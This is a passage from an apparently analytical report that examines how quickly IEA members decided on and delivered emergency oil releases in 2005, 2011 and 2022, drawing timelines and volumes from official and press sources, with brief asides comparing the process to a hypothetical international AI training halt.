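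Europe's share would come to about 9.5 million barrels of petrol over 30 days. The members would put it on their own markets, and the IEA relied on "market mechanisms" to direct it to where buyers needed it. No government had promised to ship it to the United States, so a trader had to buy the petrol, or other petrol that the release had made spare, and find a tanker. The voyage from Rotterdam to New York takes about ten days at normal speed. On 16 September, two weeks after the announcement, the Congressional Research Service (2005) still wrote that the first of the IEA supply "should reach the United States shortly".

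First-delivery time doesn't include this voyage, but drivers in Atlanta had to wait for it. A domestic measure could work sooner. The US Environmental Protection Agency allowed the sale of winter-grade petrol two weeks early, which freed fuel already in American storage tanks.

### How much of the 60 mb left the stocks

On 27 September the IEA said that it had released 42–45 mb, including 15–20 mb of refined products, according to Middle East Economic Survey's *IEA Has Released 42-45Mn Barrels Of Stocks After Hurricane Katrina* (2005). This figure is too high to be the amount delivered by day 25. Without the products, it includes at least 22 mb of crude. American refiners borrowed 9.8 mb in total, some of which they collected in October. The other members had pledged to draw about 0.29 mb/d of crude from stocks, or 8.7 mb over the full 30 days. Even if all of this crude had been delivered,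 the total would be 18.5 mb, and the American sale had made its first delivery only the day before.

So the IEA was almost certainly counting crude that companies had bought but not yet collected. The 15 to 18 mb missing from the 60 mb is also close to the 19 mb of American crude that went unsold. Perhaps the agency counted everything as released except the oil it knew had no buyer. Its figure would then include all the oil that companies in Japan and elsewhere were permitted to sell, whether or not they had sold it.

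The IEA used more careful wording in its 2011 pamphlet, writing that nearly 29 mb were "drawn" from public stocks and 23 mb were "made available" by lower obligations on industry. The 29 mb cannot be a total of offers, because the United States alone had offered 30 mb. It may well be the oil that buyers or borrowers took. The American sale and loans total 20.8 mb, so the public stocks of all other members would have supplied about 8 mb if the IEA counted both, or about 18 mb if it excluded the loans.

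The 23 mb from industry, which presumably includes Japan's 7.3 mb, is only the volume that governments allowed companies to release. Slightly less than half of the 60 mb can therefore be said with some confidence to have come from members' emergency stocks.

Other sources of oil made up for some of the unsold crude. Extra production was supposed to supply 3 percent of the planned total (roughly 2 mb), but it supplied 11 percent of the final total (6 to 7 mb). This helps explain how the IEA could say in December that "nearly all" the barrels had reached the market through stocks and higher production.

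### The IEA's verdict

The IEA's *Oil Supply Security* (2007), a review of its members' emergency arrangements, concluded that the response system "worked". Its reasons were that the decision was made "in a matter of days" and that the action helped stabilise world markets. The dates support the claim about the decision. The 26 governments agreed unanimously four days after landfall, which is fast, and two of the largest members had their legal authority in place within another five days.

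The effect on the market is harder to establish. Futures prices dropped sharply on 2 September, but Oil & Gas Journal's *Energy prices fall with input of supplies* (2005) partly attributed the fall to traders taking profits before the holiday weekend. The Congressional Research Service credited the IEA announcement and the SPR release with calming markets by early the following week. In December, analysts told The Washington Times (2005) that the release had curbed speculation, and that fuel saving by consumers and weaker Chinese demand had also lowered prices. If the IEA did calm the market in that first week, it did so almost entirely by promising oil, since hardly any apart from the American loans can have moved by then.

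Mandil went further after the September review, saying in *Statement By Claude Mandil IEA Executive Director* that oil and refined products "began flowing immediately". This was true of the American loans and may have been true of some European stocks, but the largest contribution did not make its first delivery until eleven days after he spoke.

The 30 days described the rate at which members would offer oil, and no member undertook to deliver its whole share by 2 October. The Department of Energy had planned from the start to complete its deliveries in October, after the period ended, and Mandil expected oil to keep flowing into that month.

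Slow delivery did little visible harm in 2005. Refineries that urgently needed crude had borrowed it before the sale began, and the IEA listed lower demand than expected among its reasons for ending the action. The American sale might have been quicker if buyers had been desperate for the oil, so the twelve days they took to collect the first of it don't show how fast the reserve could have delivered under pressure.

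## 2011: the Libyan war

The IEA took about four months to decide to release oil. Fighting shut down Libya's oil industry in late February 2011, and the IEA announced a release of 60 mb on 23 June. Refiners wanted the American oil more than they had in 2005. They bid for more crude than the United States offered, and the Department of Energy sold all 30.6 mb, but the first of it left the reserve on day 23, only one day sooner than in 2005.

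| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late February 2011 | about −120 | Fighting shuts down Libyan output |
| March | | US officials start lobbying for a release |
| 19 May | −35 | IEA urges oil producers to pump more |
| 8 June | −15 | OPEC leaves its output target unchanged |
| 23 June | 0 | IEA announcement; US order and notice of sale |
| 24 June | 1 | Spanish cabinet approves its obligation cut |
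| 29 June | 6 | US bids close; Spain publishes its cut |
| 30 June | 7 | US names the apparent winners |
| 11 July | 18 | US awards 28 contracts |
| 16 July | 23 | First US delivery |
| 23 July | 30 | Initial 30 days end |
| 2 September | 71 | Last US delivery |
| 15 September | 84 | IEA declares the action over |

### Four months to a decision

Libya had been producing about 1.5 mb/d, according to the Associated Press (2011). The IEA (2011) estimated that the unrest had removed 132 mb from the market by the end of May. That equals 88 days of Libya's full production, so nearly all of its oil must have been missing since early March. By 23 June the loss would have been about 167 mb, almost three times the volume that the members then offered.

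Other producers could not easily replace this oil. Libyan crude is light and very low in sulphur, and many refineries in southern Europe could not process much else. Saudi Arabia had nearly all the spare capacity in OPEC, the exporters' cartel, but its crude is high in sulphur. In March its national oil company offered blends meant to resemble the Libyan grades, but few refiners took them.

*Lessons Learned From the 2011 Strategic Petroleum Reserve Release* (Clayton, 2012), a Council on Foreign Relations paper, reports that in March senior US officials began lobbying other members to release emergency oil and at first met "nothing but resistance". Talks among all 28 members began by late April. On 6 May President Barack Obama called the rulers of Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, then sent a secret delegation to the Gulf. Later that month he pressed other leaders at the G8 summit in France.

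The Governing Board met on 19 May and said members were ready to use "all tools". The IEA urged OPEC to raise production the same day, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy (2011). OPEC declined on 8 June, and the members announced their release fifteen days later.

Before the announcement, the IEA also spoke to Saudi Arabia and China, because either could have cancelled out the release. Saudi Arabia could have pumped less, and China could have bought extra oil for the strategic reserve it was then filling. A state outside an AI halt could similarly undermine the halt by expanding its own training runs.

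### The reasons for the wait

The IEA's announcement came with an explanation of why it had waited, which Dow Jones Newswires (2011) reprinted. The IEA said the war began when many European refineries were closed for seasonal maintenance and needed less crude. By June they were starting up again to make fuel for the summer driving season. OPEC's refusal then meant that the extra crude might not come, and the IEA judged that the two together posed an "imminent risk".

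The Board reasoned similarly in 1990, when it decided that other producers could cover the loss from Iraq and Kuwait. Members have generally preferred to let producers with spare capacity act first, and in 2011 they waited until OPEC had formally declined to do so.

The argument about maintenance is weaker. Clayton notes that commercial crude stocks in Europe were already well below normal for the season by March, so refiners were short of oil even while some plants were closed. European refineries ran at over 85 percent of capacity in December 2010 but below 80 percent by April. Glick's *A Look at the IEA 2011 Release of Strategic Oil Reserves* links this fall to the difficulty of replacing Libyan crude with sour crude from the Middle East. If this is right, the shortage was partly responsible for low refinery activity, and the IEA was wrong to treat that low activity as a reason to wait.

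Some analysts thought that Western governments were using Libya as a pretext to lower fuel prices and help a weak economic recovery, since they could not get more public spending approved. In Energia.gr's *IEA May Have Strayed From Mission In Oil Stock Release* (2011), analysts complained that the agency was trying to prevent economic damage from high prices, when its job was to respond to sudden losses of supply. According to UPI, the IEA replied that it would have been tempted to act in February if price had been its motive.

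The delay is poor evidence for either side, because the decision needed the consent of governments that wanted different things. The US government may well have cared about prices in March but been unable to persuade the others. A French official later told Reuters that Germany and Italy had been "not much in favor" of the decision even in June, although the vote was unanimous. The members evidently needed about three months to overcome their disagreements. If they had all shared the American view in March, they might have decided in a few weeks.

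### What the members did after 23 June

Only twelve countries had to release oil. The Board limited the action to members that held emergency stocks and used more than 1 percent of the IEA's oil, on the grounds that releases in the main trading centres would be enough. The other sixteen members agreed to the plan and had nothing further to carry out. (The IEA's pamphlet of 2012 mentions only eight contributing countries, but its own table from the time lists twelve.)

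The table, which the IEA (2011) issued on 11 July, gives these volumes:

| Country | Volume (mb) | Of which crude (mb) | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30.6 | 30.6 | Public stocks |
| Japan | 7.9 | 4.0 (estimate) | Obligation cut |
| South Korea | 3.5 | 2.0 | Public stocks |
| France | 3.2 | 0 | Obligation cut |
| United Kingdom | 3.0 | 0.6 (estimate) | Obligation cut |
| Germany | 2.8 | 1.6 | Public stocks |
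| Italy | 2.5 | 0 | Obligation cut |
| Spain | 2.3 | 0 | Obligation cut |
| Netherlands | 1.2 | 1.0 | Public stocks |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 0 | Obligation cut |
| Poland | 1.0 | 0.3 | Obligation cut |
| Belgium | 0.8 | 0 | Mostly obligation cut |

Spain's cabinet approved the cut on Friday 24 June, the day after the announcement, and the government published the decision the following Wednesday in Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 24 de junio de 2011* (2011). The legal delay was one day if companies could rely on the cabinet's decision, and six if they had to wait for its publication.

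Germany needed more steps. The economics ministry must first issue an ordinance that lets EBV, the country's stockholding agency, hold less oil than the law normally requires, according to the agency's guide *Mineralölpflichtbevorratung in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2026). EBV's *Release* adds that the ordinance must appear in the Federal Law Gazette before the agency writes to its member companies to offer each a share in proportion to the fees it pays. The companies buy the oil at market prices and distribute it through their usual channels. EBV used this procedure in 2011, but its guide gives no dates for the individual steps.

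The IEA's table puts an upper limit on how long governments took to act. It gives the results of tenders for public stocks and estimates how much oil the obligation cuts had made available by 11 July (day 18). Read literally, this means all twelve governments had taken the necessary legal steps by then. Japan, South Korea, France, Italy and the United Kingdom may have acted much sooner, as Japan did in 2005, when it took five days.

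The breakdown within the table is less reliable. It includes 1.6 mb of German crude, but according to the EBV's guide, the agency gained the power to release crude only when the law was revised in 2012. The IEA also warned that the final split between crude and products might differ slightly.

On the day of the announcement, the IEA said that oil should start reaching the market "around the end of next week", or about day 8. This is plausible for Spain, where companies could sell their own stocks as soon as the cut took effect, but it was far too optimistic for the United States, which was supplying half the oil.

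### The American sale

The United States had no legal delay. Obama authorised the sale on 23 June, and the Department of Energy issued the notice of sale the same day. In 2005, the notice came four days after the President's order. According to the Department of Energy's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Annual Report for Calendar Year 2011* (2012), the 2011 notice offered 30.237 mb of light, sweet crude from three storage sites. Bidding closed on 29 June with more than 90 offers, and the Department named the apparent winners a day later.

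Over the next eleven days, the winners had to supply letters of credit and the Department had to check that each was valid. On 11 July it awarded 28 contracts to 15 companies for 30.64 mb, slightly more than it had offered. The first delivery came five days later, on 16 July, and the last tanker finished loading on 2 September. Buyers received 30.592 mb in total.

The sale partly answers the question left open in 2005 of whether eager buyers would speed up deliveries from the reserve. They made the sale larger, but the first delivery still took 23 days. Eighteen of those days passed before any company held a contract, and a refiner that badly wanted the oil could do little to shorten that stage.

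The contracts also set the pace of delivery. They specified August, and the buyers had to arrange transport. The Department allowed earlier collection on request, so 16 deliveries totalling 8.3 mb, just over a quarter of the oil sold, went out in July. The Department doesn't say why it chose August. Refiners usually arrange their crude some weeks ahead, so most had probably already bought what they needed for July.

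The reserve could in principle deliver 4.265 mb/d, even with one large tank out of service. At that rate, the whole sale would have left the caverns in little more than a week, so pumping capacity was not the limit. According to Energia.gr, the Department expected to deliver 6.78 mb in the busiest week, 22–28 August, or slightly less than 1 mb/d. Some buyers were late, so 2.2 mb due between 8 and 21 August slipped into that week. Four-fifths of the oil went to marine terminals, where the buyers had to bring in 48 tankers, and under that year's rules some companies needed individual waivers from American shipping law.

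As in 2005, the American delivery schedule extended beyond 30 days, although Nobuo Tanaka, then the IEA's Executive Director, had announced that members would release 60 mb "in the coming month". When the 30 days ended on 23 July, the United States had delivered at most 8.3 mb of its share. The IEA (2011) acknowledged in its 30-day review that much of the oil was "only now entering the physical market".

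### How much buyers took

The Governing Board ended the action at its meeting of 14–15 September. The IEA (2011) reported that buyers had by then taken 97 percent of the public stocks on offer, compared with 73 percent in 2005, after Hurricane Katrina. In July the agency had already said that demand for government oil was greater than after Katrina.

The difference between 2005 and 2011 was larger than these percentages suggest. In 2005 the United States sold only 11 of the 30 mb it offered, and the IEA must have counted the loans to refiners as well to reach 73 percent. In 2011 the United States sold everything it offered and made no loans. If the 97 percent refers to the 38.1 mb of public stocks in the July table, buyers took about 37 mb. In that case, the remaining 1 mb or so must have been in South Korea, Germany, the Netherlands or Belgium, which together would have sold about 85 percent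 of what they offered.

Demand was stronger than after Katrina because the oil suited the shortage. Katrina had cost the Gulf Coast more refining capacity than crude, whereas in 2011 refineries were working and the world was short of the light, sweet grades that the United States was selling. Clayton adds that the oil was priced below the market rate, which would have attracted buyers anyway. The high take-up shows that the oil was useful to refiners at that price, but it doesn't prove that they would have run short of crude without it.

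None of this applies to the other 22 mb, which governments freed by lowering the stocks that companies had to hold. The IEA has no take-up figure for this oil. Analysts at Goldman Sachs expected the lower requirements to have an "almost negligible" effect on prices, because companies already held more than the law required.

European refiners had particular reasons to hold on to their stocks. Of the 17.8 mb that Europe contributed, 14.3 mb was refined products, mostly diesel. Demand for diesel was weak, and refining margins in southern Europe were so low that some plants were losing money on each barrel they processed. More diesel on the market would have reduced margins further. As in 2005, much of the oil was of the wrong kind, because European refiners needed crude and their governments mostly released refined products.

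The IEA defended the cuts in its monthly *Oil Market Report*. It conceded that they might produce no announced sales or visible movements of oil, but called them "no less effective" because companies would use the extra freedom as the market required. Clayton accepts this in theory but doubts that it happened in 2011. He is probably right, because companies already held surplus oil that they were free to sell and had not sold it. About 37 of the 60 mb, or 62 percent, can confidently be counted as having left the stocks. The equivalent share in 2005 was slightly less than half.

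### The dispute over timing

Critics said that the action had come "three months too late", a phrase the IEA quoted in July to answer it. Prices partly support this criticism. Brent, the main international benchmark for crude, peaked for the year in April at just under $127 a barrel, according to the Austrian economic chamber, WKO. The IEA announced its action two months later. Brent fell 6 percent that day and another 2 percent the next, but by the first week of July it was $4 above its 23 June close.

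Clayton believes an announcement in March or April might have calmed the rise in prices towards their peak. He also thinks the long negotiations themselves did harm, because traders spent the spring guessing whether a release was coming. On 5 May crude fell by about $10 amid rumours that Obama had begun serious consultations. The guessing continued after the announcement, and prices jumped again in July when news emerged that Germany and Italy opposed a second release.

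Other critics doubted that anyone still needed the oil in June. Guy Caruso of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, pointed out that the disruption was several months old and that the industry had already rearranged much of its supply. Most refiners he had talked to seemed to have enough crude. Europe's low stocks are evidence against his view, though they had been low since March, when a release would have done more good.

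The IEA answered that it had acted to prevent a shortage in the third quarter and that nobody should judge the action by prices. Its deputy head, Richard Jones, told the US Senate in January 2012 that the release had played "at least a partial role" in avoiding a damaging price spike that summer. Some independent analysts agreed, including Edward Morse of Citigroup. The claim is hard to test because other factors also pushed prices down later in the year. Libyan output recovered to half its pre-war level by December, Saudi production reached its highest level in over three decades, and the IEA repeatedly lowered its forecasts of oil demand. Even a 0.5 mb/d fall in demand, sustained for two years, would amount to 365 mb, six times the release.

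Differences between prices are better evidence of the release's effect than the price level. After Libya's exports stopped, low-sulphur Brent became much more expensive than high-sulphur crude from Dubai, and buyers paid a premium for immediate delivery. The gap with Dubai largely closed in the second half of 2011. The premium for immediate delivery almost disappeared when the IEA announced the release, then returned strongly in the autumn, once all the emergency oil had been delivered. These changes suggest that the release eased a real shortage of low-sulphur crude for a few months. Energia.gr's *IEA Stock Release Had Bigger Effect than Most Realize* (2011) drew a similar conclusion from such indicators in July.

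Trade flows support this too. The American crude stayed in the United States, where it replaced imports from West Africa, and European refiners could then buy the West African cargoes. This indirectly supplied Europe with crude that its refineries could use.

The IEA's description of the release as a "bridge" until more OPEC oil arrived is harder to defend. The IEA itself estimated that OPEC had already raised production by 0.84 mb/d in June, and the United States delivered nearly three-quarters of its crude in August. Some of the extra OPEC oil was probably still at sea for part of that time, but most of the emergency crude reached refiners alongside the new supply instead of before it, as intended. Acting on 8 June, as soon as OPEC had refused, would have started the release fifteen days earlier. A decision in March, even with the same 23 days to the first delivery, would have put American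 crude on the market in April, while Brent was at its peak.

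## 2022: two releases after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

IEA members agreed to two collective releases in 2022, of about 60 million barrels on 1 March and about 120 million more on 1 April. The United States ordered its own sales on the day of the first decision and the day before the second, and buyers took nearly all the crude it offered. But the first US sale under the second decision took 43 days to deliver any oil, and the last US delivery came two months late.

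| Date | Days from 1 March | Days from 1 April | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2022 | −5 | | Russia invades Ukraine |
| 1 March | 0 | | First IEA decision; President's finding |
| 2 March | 1 | | US notice of sale |
| 16 March | 15 | | US awards contracts |
| 31 March | 30 | −1 | US announces a release of 180 mb |
| 1 April | 31 | 0 | Second IEA decision; second US notice of sale |
| 7 April | 37 | 6 | IEA publishes the volumes |
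| 21 April | 51 | 20 | US awards contracts from the second notice |
| 4 May | 64 | 33 | Australia orders the sale of its oil in Texas |
| 14 May | 74 | 43 | First delivery from the second US sale |
| 31 May | 91 | 60 | Last delivery from the first US sale |
| 10 June | 101 | 70 | First delivery of Australia's oil |
| 1 July | 122 | 91 | Last delivery from the second US sale |
| 31 October | 244 | 213 | Planned end of the US release |
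| 1 January 2023 | 306 | 275 | Actual end of the US release |

### The two decisions

Ministers from the 31 member countries met on 1 March, five days after the invasion, and agreed unanimously to release 60 mb, which the IEA described as 2 mb/d for 30 days. Each government then spent a few days working out what it could offer. Later that week the offers came to 61.7 mb, and the IEA eventually put the total at 62.7 mb.

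The members decided far sooner than in 2011, before they had lost much oil. Sanctions and nervous buyers threatened Russian exports, but as late as September Oil & Gas Journal's *Journally Speaking* (2022) treated a sharp fall in Russian output as still to come. The Governing Board acted on an expected loss, without waiting for production figures to confirm it. In 1990 it had declined to act because other producers could replace the missing barrels.

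Ministers agreed to a second release on Friday 1 April, but this time they didn't announce a volume. The IEA promised details early the following week. On Tuesday BOE Report, an energy news site, reported that the silence was adding to the confusion in the market. The IEA published the total on Thursday, 120 mb over six months. If states announced an AI halt this way, with the terms to follow, developers would spend most of a week not knowing what they had to stop.

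| | March action (mb) | April action (mb) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | about 60 |
| Japan | 7.5 | 15 |
| Other members | about 25 | about 45 |
| Total | 62.7 | 120 |

According to Fortune India, the other members' offers in March included 18.6 million barrels from European countries, 4.4 million from South Korea and 1.6 million from Australia. Some contributions were much smaller. Forecourt Retailer reported that Ireland's stockholding agency was preparing to release 451,000 barrels, the country's share of the April action.

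The United States supplied about half of each total. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Annual Report for Calendar Year 2022* (2023) puts the country's share of IEA oil consumption at 42.3 percent, which would have meant contributing about 51 mb to the 120 mb release. But the IEA told Reuters that its consumption formula produced the U.S. contribution of 60 mb, according to Arab News' *IEA details plan to release 120mn barrels of oil to cool prices*. Both can be true if the formula divides the total only among participating members.

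In late April, the IEA (2022) reported that about three-quarters of the 182.7 mb in the two actions (about 137 mb) would come from public stocks, and the rest (about 46 mb) from cuts in the stocks that companies must hold. The United States accounted for 90.6 mb of the public stocks, according to the IEA country table cited by Paraskova (2022). The other members therefore relied about equally on public stocks and obligation cuts.

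### How the April pledge fitted into the American plan

On 31 March, the day before the ministers met, President Joe Biden announced that the United States would release about 1 mb/d for six months, or 180 mb. The IEA counted about 60 mb of this as the American share of the April action. The other members added 60 mb, so the IEA expected around 240 mb to reach the market over the six months.

The American plan included less than 180 mb of new oil. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Second Emergency Notice of Sale of Crude Oil* (2022) describes 20 mb of the total as "already scheduled" for release in May. In the final accounts, the six sales that followed Biden's announcement delivered 150.1 mb, and the Department reached 180.3 mb only by including the 30.1 mb it had sold under the IEA's March decision.

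The United States therefore released about 90 mb beyond its two IEA pledges, rather than the 120 mb one might have expected on the day of the announcement. Adding the March action's 62.7 mb to the IEA's 240 mb would count the first American sale twice.

### The first American sale

On 1 March, Biden signed the necessary finding that the country's obligations under the international energy program required a sale. In his 2005 finding, President Bush had also cited a supply emergency and a severe rise in prices, but Biden used the IEA decision itself as the legal ground, which let him act within hours of the meeting. His order of 31 March cannot have relied on the second IEA decision in the same way, because the ministers made it a day later.

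The U.S. Department of Energy issued its notice of sale on 2 March. Thirteen companies submitted 109 bids, and on 16 March the Department announced contracts with seven of them for 30.2 mb, slightly more than it had offered (U.S. Department of Energy, 2022). Marathon Petroleum bought 16.1 mb of this. The Department planned to make deliveries between 1 April and 31 May, but buyers could collect oil in March if they could arrange it.

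So the first oil probably left between day 15, when the companies got their contracts, and day 31, when the regular delivery period opened. The IEA wrote that members began releasing stocks in March, without naming them. The level of oil in the reserve doesn't show when the first emergency oil left, because the Department was making other deliveries at the same time. Congress had ordered a sale of 18 mb, which ended on 31 March, and refiners borrowed another 20 mb between January and June. Over the year the reserve shrank by about 222 mb, about 41 mb more than the emergency sales.

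The last of 104 shipments left on 31 May, as planned, but the plan was slow compared with what the IEA had described, a release of 2 mb/d for 30 days. That release would have ended on 31 March, the day before regular deliveries of the American half began.

### The first sale under the second decision

The Department issued its next notice on 1 April, the day of the IEA meeting. Sixteen companies submitted 126 bids by 12 April. Twelve companies won contracts for the full 30 mb on 21 April, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Sales From Strategic Petroleum Reserve to Combat Putin's Price Hike* (2022). The first oil left on 14 May, 43 days after the meeting.

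In 2005 and 2011, the first delivery from the American sale took 24 and 23 days. In 2022, the wait between contract and first delivery alone took that long. The Department had planned this wait, since its April notice scheduled the first releases for May. S&P Global's *Valero, Motiva, ExxonMobil take largest shares of US SPR's May-June sale* (2022) gave the delivery period as 15 May to 30 June, and actual deliveries ran from 14 May to 1 July. Buyers and pipelines therefore kept almost exactly to the schedule, which the Department could have started earlier.

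The 43 days make the response look slower than it was. Refiners did not have to wait until 14 May for emergency oil, because they were receiving crude from the March sale throughout April and May. When two releases overlap, the date of the second one's first delivery shows when the Department chose to add more oil, but is weak evidence of how quickly it could have done so.

The pattern continued through the rest of the year:

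| Notice of sale | Offered (mb) | Delivered (mb) | Delivery period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 30 | 30.1 | until 31 May |
| 1 April | 30 | 29.9 | 14 May to 1 July |
| 24 May | 40 | 36.2 | 27 June to 16 August |
| 14 June | 45 | 38.8 | 15 August to 1 October |
| July | 20 | 20.0 | 16 September to 31 October |
| September | 10 | 10.1 | 1 to 30 November |
| 19 October | 15 | 15.0 | 1 December to 1 January |
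| Total | 190 | 180.3 | |

The Department did not get faster as it repeated the procedure. The sale of 24 May took 34 days from notice to first delivery, the sale of 14 June took 62 and the last one took 43. The Department matched later sales to the oil industry's usual delivery periods, so a quicker tender would only have made the winning bidders wait longer for their oil.

The reserve released an average of 0.98 mb/d in June, but its caverns could have delivered much more. On 31 December, after the reserve's stock had fallen by more than a third in a year, the Department still rated it as able to deliver 2.26 mb/d for 90 days.

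The Department had one unfamiliar legal task, which was to remove 15.7 mb of the oil from a foreign trade zone at Big Hill in Texas. American customs law treats such a zone as outside the country for import purposes. The Department had never removed oil of this kind from the reserve and needed help from customs brokers. It shipped all 15.7 mb between 2 July and 29 August. The sale that included the first of these barrels finished 16 days late, but the Department's account does not link the delay to the customs work.

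The Department sold to the highest qualified bidders, whatever their nationality. In April, Unipec America, the trading arm of a Chinese state oil company, bought 0.95 mb. The Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Crude Oil Sales* (2023) records that some members of Congress worried about purchases by Chinese-linked companies and about reported shipments to refineries in China.

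### Japan's two routes

Japan offered 7.5 mb in March and 15 mb in April. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the second pledge, which Hart Energy called a record, on 7 April, six days after the ministers' decision. Together the two pledges came to almost 5 percent of Japan's reserves, which stood at about 470 mb at the end of January.

In 1991, 2005 and 2011, Japan met its share by lowering the stocks that companies must hold. In 2022 it did so again, and it also released state-owned oil for a collective action for the first time. The IEA (2022) explained that Japan's contribution to the April action was mostly crude because of what its government stocks contained.

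The size of the pledges may explain why Japan added the second route. In 2005, it had been enough to lower the companies' stockholding requirement by three days' worth of oil. By 2022 the country used less oil, and its 470 mb of reserves would last 236 days at about 2 mb a day. To free 22.5 mb from companies alone, the government would have had to lower the requirement by about eleven days. Companies that already had little oil to spare might not have used so large a cut.

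To release its own crude, the Japanese government must sell the oil and have it moved from a storage base by tanker or pipeline. Lowering the amount of oil that companies are obliged to hold requires neither step. In March 2022, the IEA wrote that lowering these obligations "can take a matter of days", while members would launch tenders and loans of government stocks "over the coming weeks".

The comparison is biased in favor of obligation cuts because it counts only the time until companies are allowed to release oil. Japan's 2005 cut was in force by day 5, but a week later the ministry may still have had no delivery figures of its own.

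Releases of state-owned crude are at least recorded, and one record suggests that Japan's were slow or irregular. Oil & Gas Journal's breakdown of the government stocks that members released in June 2022 lists only the United States, Europe and South Korea, whose volumes add up to the full 33.8 mb, apart from rounding. Japan therefore released little or no state-owned oil that month, the third of the six covered by the April action. It may have delivered some in April or May, but it is unlikely to have moved most of a 15 mb pledge through a new tender procedure so soon.

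Kishida's announcement fixed Japan's share and committed his government politically, but the ministry still had to carry out both legal acts, lowering the obligation and offering the state's crude for sale. In the six days before the announcement, Japanese officials could prepare these measures but did not yet have a published volume to put in them.

### South Korea, Germany and the United Kingdom

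South Korea also drew on public stocks, releasing 2 mb of crude and 0.6 mb of middle distillates (mainly diesel and heating oil) in June. This is a little over half of what it had pledged in March alone, so it was evidently spreading its releases over several months.

Germany and the United Kingdom were among the largest contributors, according to Paraskova. As in 2011, Germany needed a ministerial ordinance before its stockholding agency, EBV, could offer oil to its member companies, while the United Kingdom could contribute only by reducing the stocks that companies were obliged to hold.

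In the April action, European members as a group relied mainly on lowering the amount of oil companies had to hold in reserve, and most of the oil they offered was refined products. Public agencies in Europe released just 2 million barrels of products in June. Judging whether companies used the rest of the allowance requires looking at their stocks.

The evidence is mixed. Industry stocks of refined products across the OECD, which includes every IEA country, rose by 6.9 million barrels in June, which is hard to reconcile with heavy use of the European cuts. But these stocks also rise when refineries run harder or companies buy government oil, and the figure includes American and Asian stocks.

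National figures are more informative. In June 2022, Italy held emergency stocks equal to 83 days of net imports, Austria 84 and Ireland 80, according to Eurostat data reported by Chronicle.lu. European law normally requires 90. Italy had cut companies' stockholding obligation in 2011, and this time companies probably did draw down their stocks under the lower requirement. The number of days also depends on which year's imports a country uses as the base, so the shortfall cannot be converted directly into barrels released.

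### Australia's oil in Texas

Australia stored some of its emergency crude at the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve's Big Hill site under a 2020 agreement. It owned 1.69 million barrels there at the start of 2022, close to the 1.6 million barrels it pledged in the March action.

On 3 May the Department of Energy exchanged Australia's low-sulphur crude for 1.76 mb of high-sulphur crude. The next day the Australian government told the Department to sell 1.41 mb to Marathon and 0.35 mb to Shell. Five shipments left between 10 and 27 June.

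If this oil was part of the March action, Australia took 64 days to give the order and 101 days to make its first delivery. Counted from the April decision, the figures are 33 and 70 days. The buyers were already known when the order arrived, so the 37 days before the first delivery probably went to fitting Australia's barrels into a schedule already full of American emergency sales, not to finding customers. A government that stores oil abroad depends on the host country's pumps, pipelines and delivery schedule, even if it keeps the right to decide when to sell.

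Such arrangements are common in Europe. In June 2022, 22 EU countries held part of their emergency stocks in another member state, and Luxembourg held 93 percent of its stocks abroad. When the European Commission evaluated the EU's oil stock rules, it found that the management of cross-border stocks could be improved. In June 2023 it launched a web platform where companies can ask to hold stocks in another EU country and national authorities can check and approve the requests. This should make it clearer who holds what and where. But the platform only deals with holding the oil, and a country in an emergency would still need the host country's help to move it.

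### First delivery and completion compared

The dates of first delivery and completion give different impressions of the same releases:

| Release | Counted from | First delivery | Last delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First US sale | 1 March | about day 15 to 31 | day 91 |
| Australia's oil in Texas | 1 March | day 101 | day 118 |
| Second US sale | 1 April | day 43 | day 91 |
| All US sales after 31 March | 1 April | day 43 | day 275 |

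Australia began at least two months after the United States but delivered everything in only 17 days, because it had so little to sell. It finished less than four weeks after the first American sale ended. The second American sale started more slowly than those in earlier years but was complete by day 91, the same as the first.

Whether the United States was late overall depends on which promise it is measured against. It had pledged about 60 mb to the April action over six months, and the sales announced on 1 April and 24 May delivered 66.1 mb by 16 August. If the first barrels sold after the IEA decision count towards the pledge, the country met it by day 137 at the latest, well within the six months.

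The U.S. government missed the deadline in its own plan. In July, the Department of Energy's *DOE Issues Fifth Emergency Notice of Sale of Crude Oil* (2022) still listed the end of October as the finish date. By the end of that month, the Department had delivered 155.1 mb, or 86 percent of the final total. It postponed 10 mb to November and 15 mb to December.

The delay arose partly because the May and June sales together delivered 10 mb less than the Department had offered, and partly because of the Department's own decisions, not because of pumping capacity. It offered only 20 mb in July, another 10 mb in September and the last 15 mb in October. Finishing by the end of October would have required larger sales in the summer.

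The U.S. Department of Energy's announcements concealed some of this delay by counting contracted oil as oil already supplied. On 18 October, *DOE Announces Continued Action To Protect American Consumers* (2022) claimed that the release had "already" provided about 165 mb. At most 155 mb can have left the reserve by then, because the 10 mb for November was still in the caverns.

### Official reviews of the releases

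The IEA's public accounts of the 2022 releases contain much less that can be checked than the American delivery records do. In late October 2022 the agency told Platts that both actions remained active, and the Governing Board ended them at its 21–22 June 2023 meeting. In its closing statement, the IEA (2023) wrote that members had completed deliveries from public reserves by the end of 2022.

The closing statement gives no dates or delivered volumes for individual countries, so readers can't use it to identify members that were late or delivered less than they promised. It also omits the share of public stocks that buyers took, which the agency published for 2005 and 2011.

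The European Commission (2022) adopted a recommendation on the releases on 1 June, while they were still under way. It counted 18 EU countries that had taken part and pledged voluntary contributions. The EU's emergency stocks were at their lowest volume since 2013, partly because the stockholding requirement reflected the unusually low imports of 2020. The Commission asked governments not to rebuild their stocks in the short term unless their own security required it. It did not measure how fast countries had released oil.

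The American annual report comes closest to a review of how a member carried out its pledges. The Department's standard is that pipelines and terminals should be able to carry away 120 percent of what the caverns can supply, to leave room for delays. At the end of 2021 they could carry away 83 percent. The Department nevertheless concluded that its distribution system had been "up to the task" in 2022. That is fair for a release of about 1 mb/d, roughly a quarter of what the system could carry, but it doesn't show how the system would cope with a faster one.

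If the IEA's statement about public reserves is right, about 137 of the 182.7 mb, or three-quarters, certainly left members' emergency stocks. That share was larger than in 2005 or 2011, mainly because the United States sold so much and Japan added state-owned crude. The other 46 mb came from obligation cuts, for which the agency gave no completion date. The IEA did not require members to restore their normal stock levels until after the first quarter of 2024, so companies could keep using the lower requirements for more than a year after the last public oil had left.

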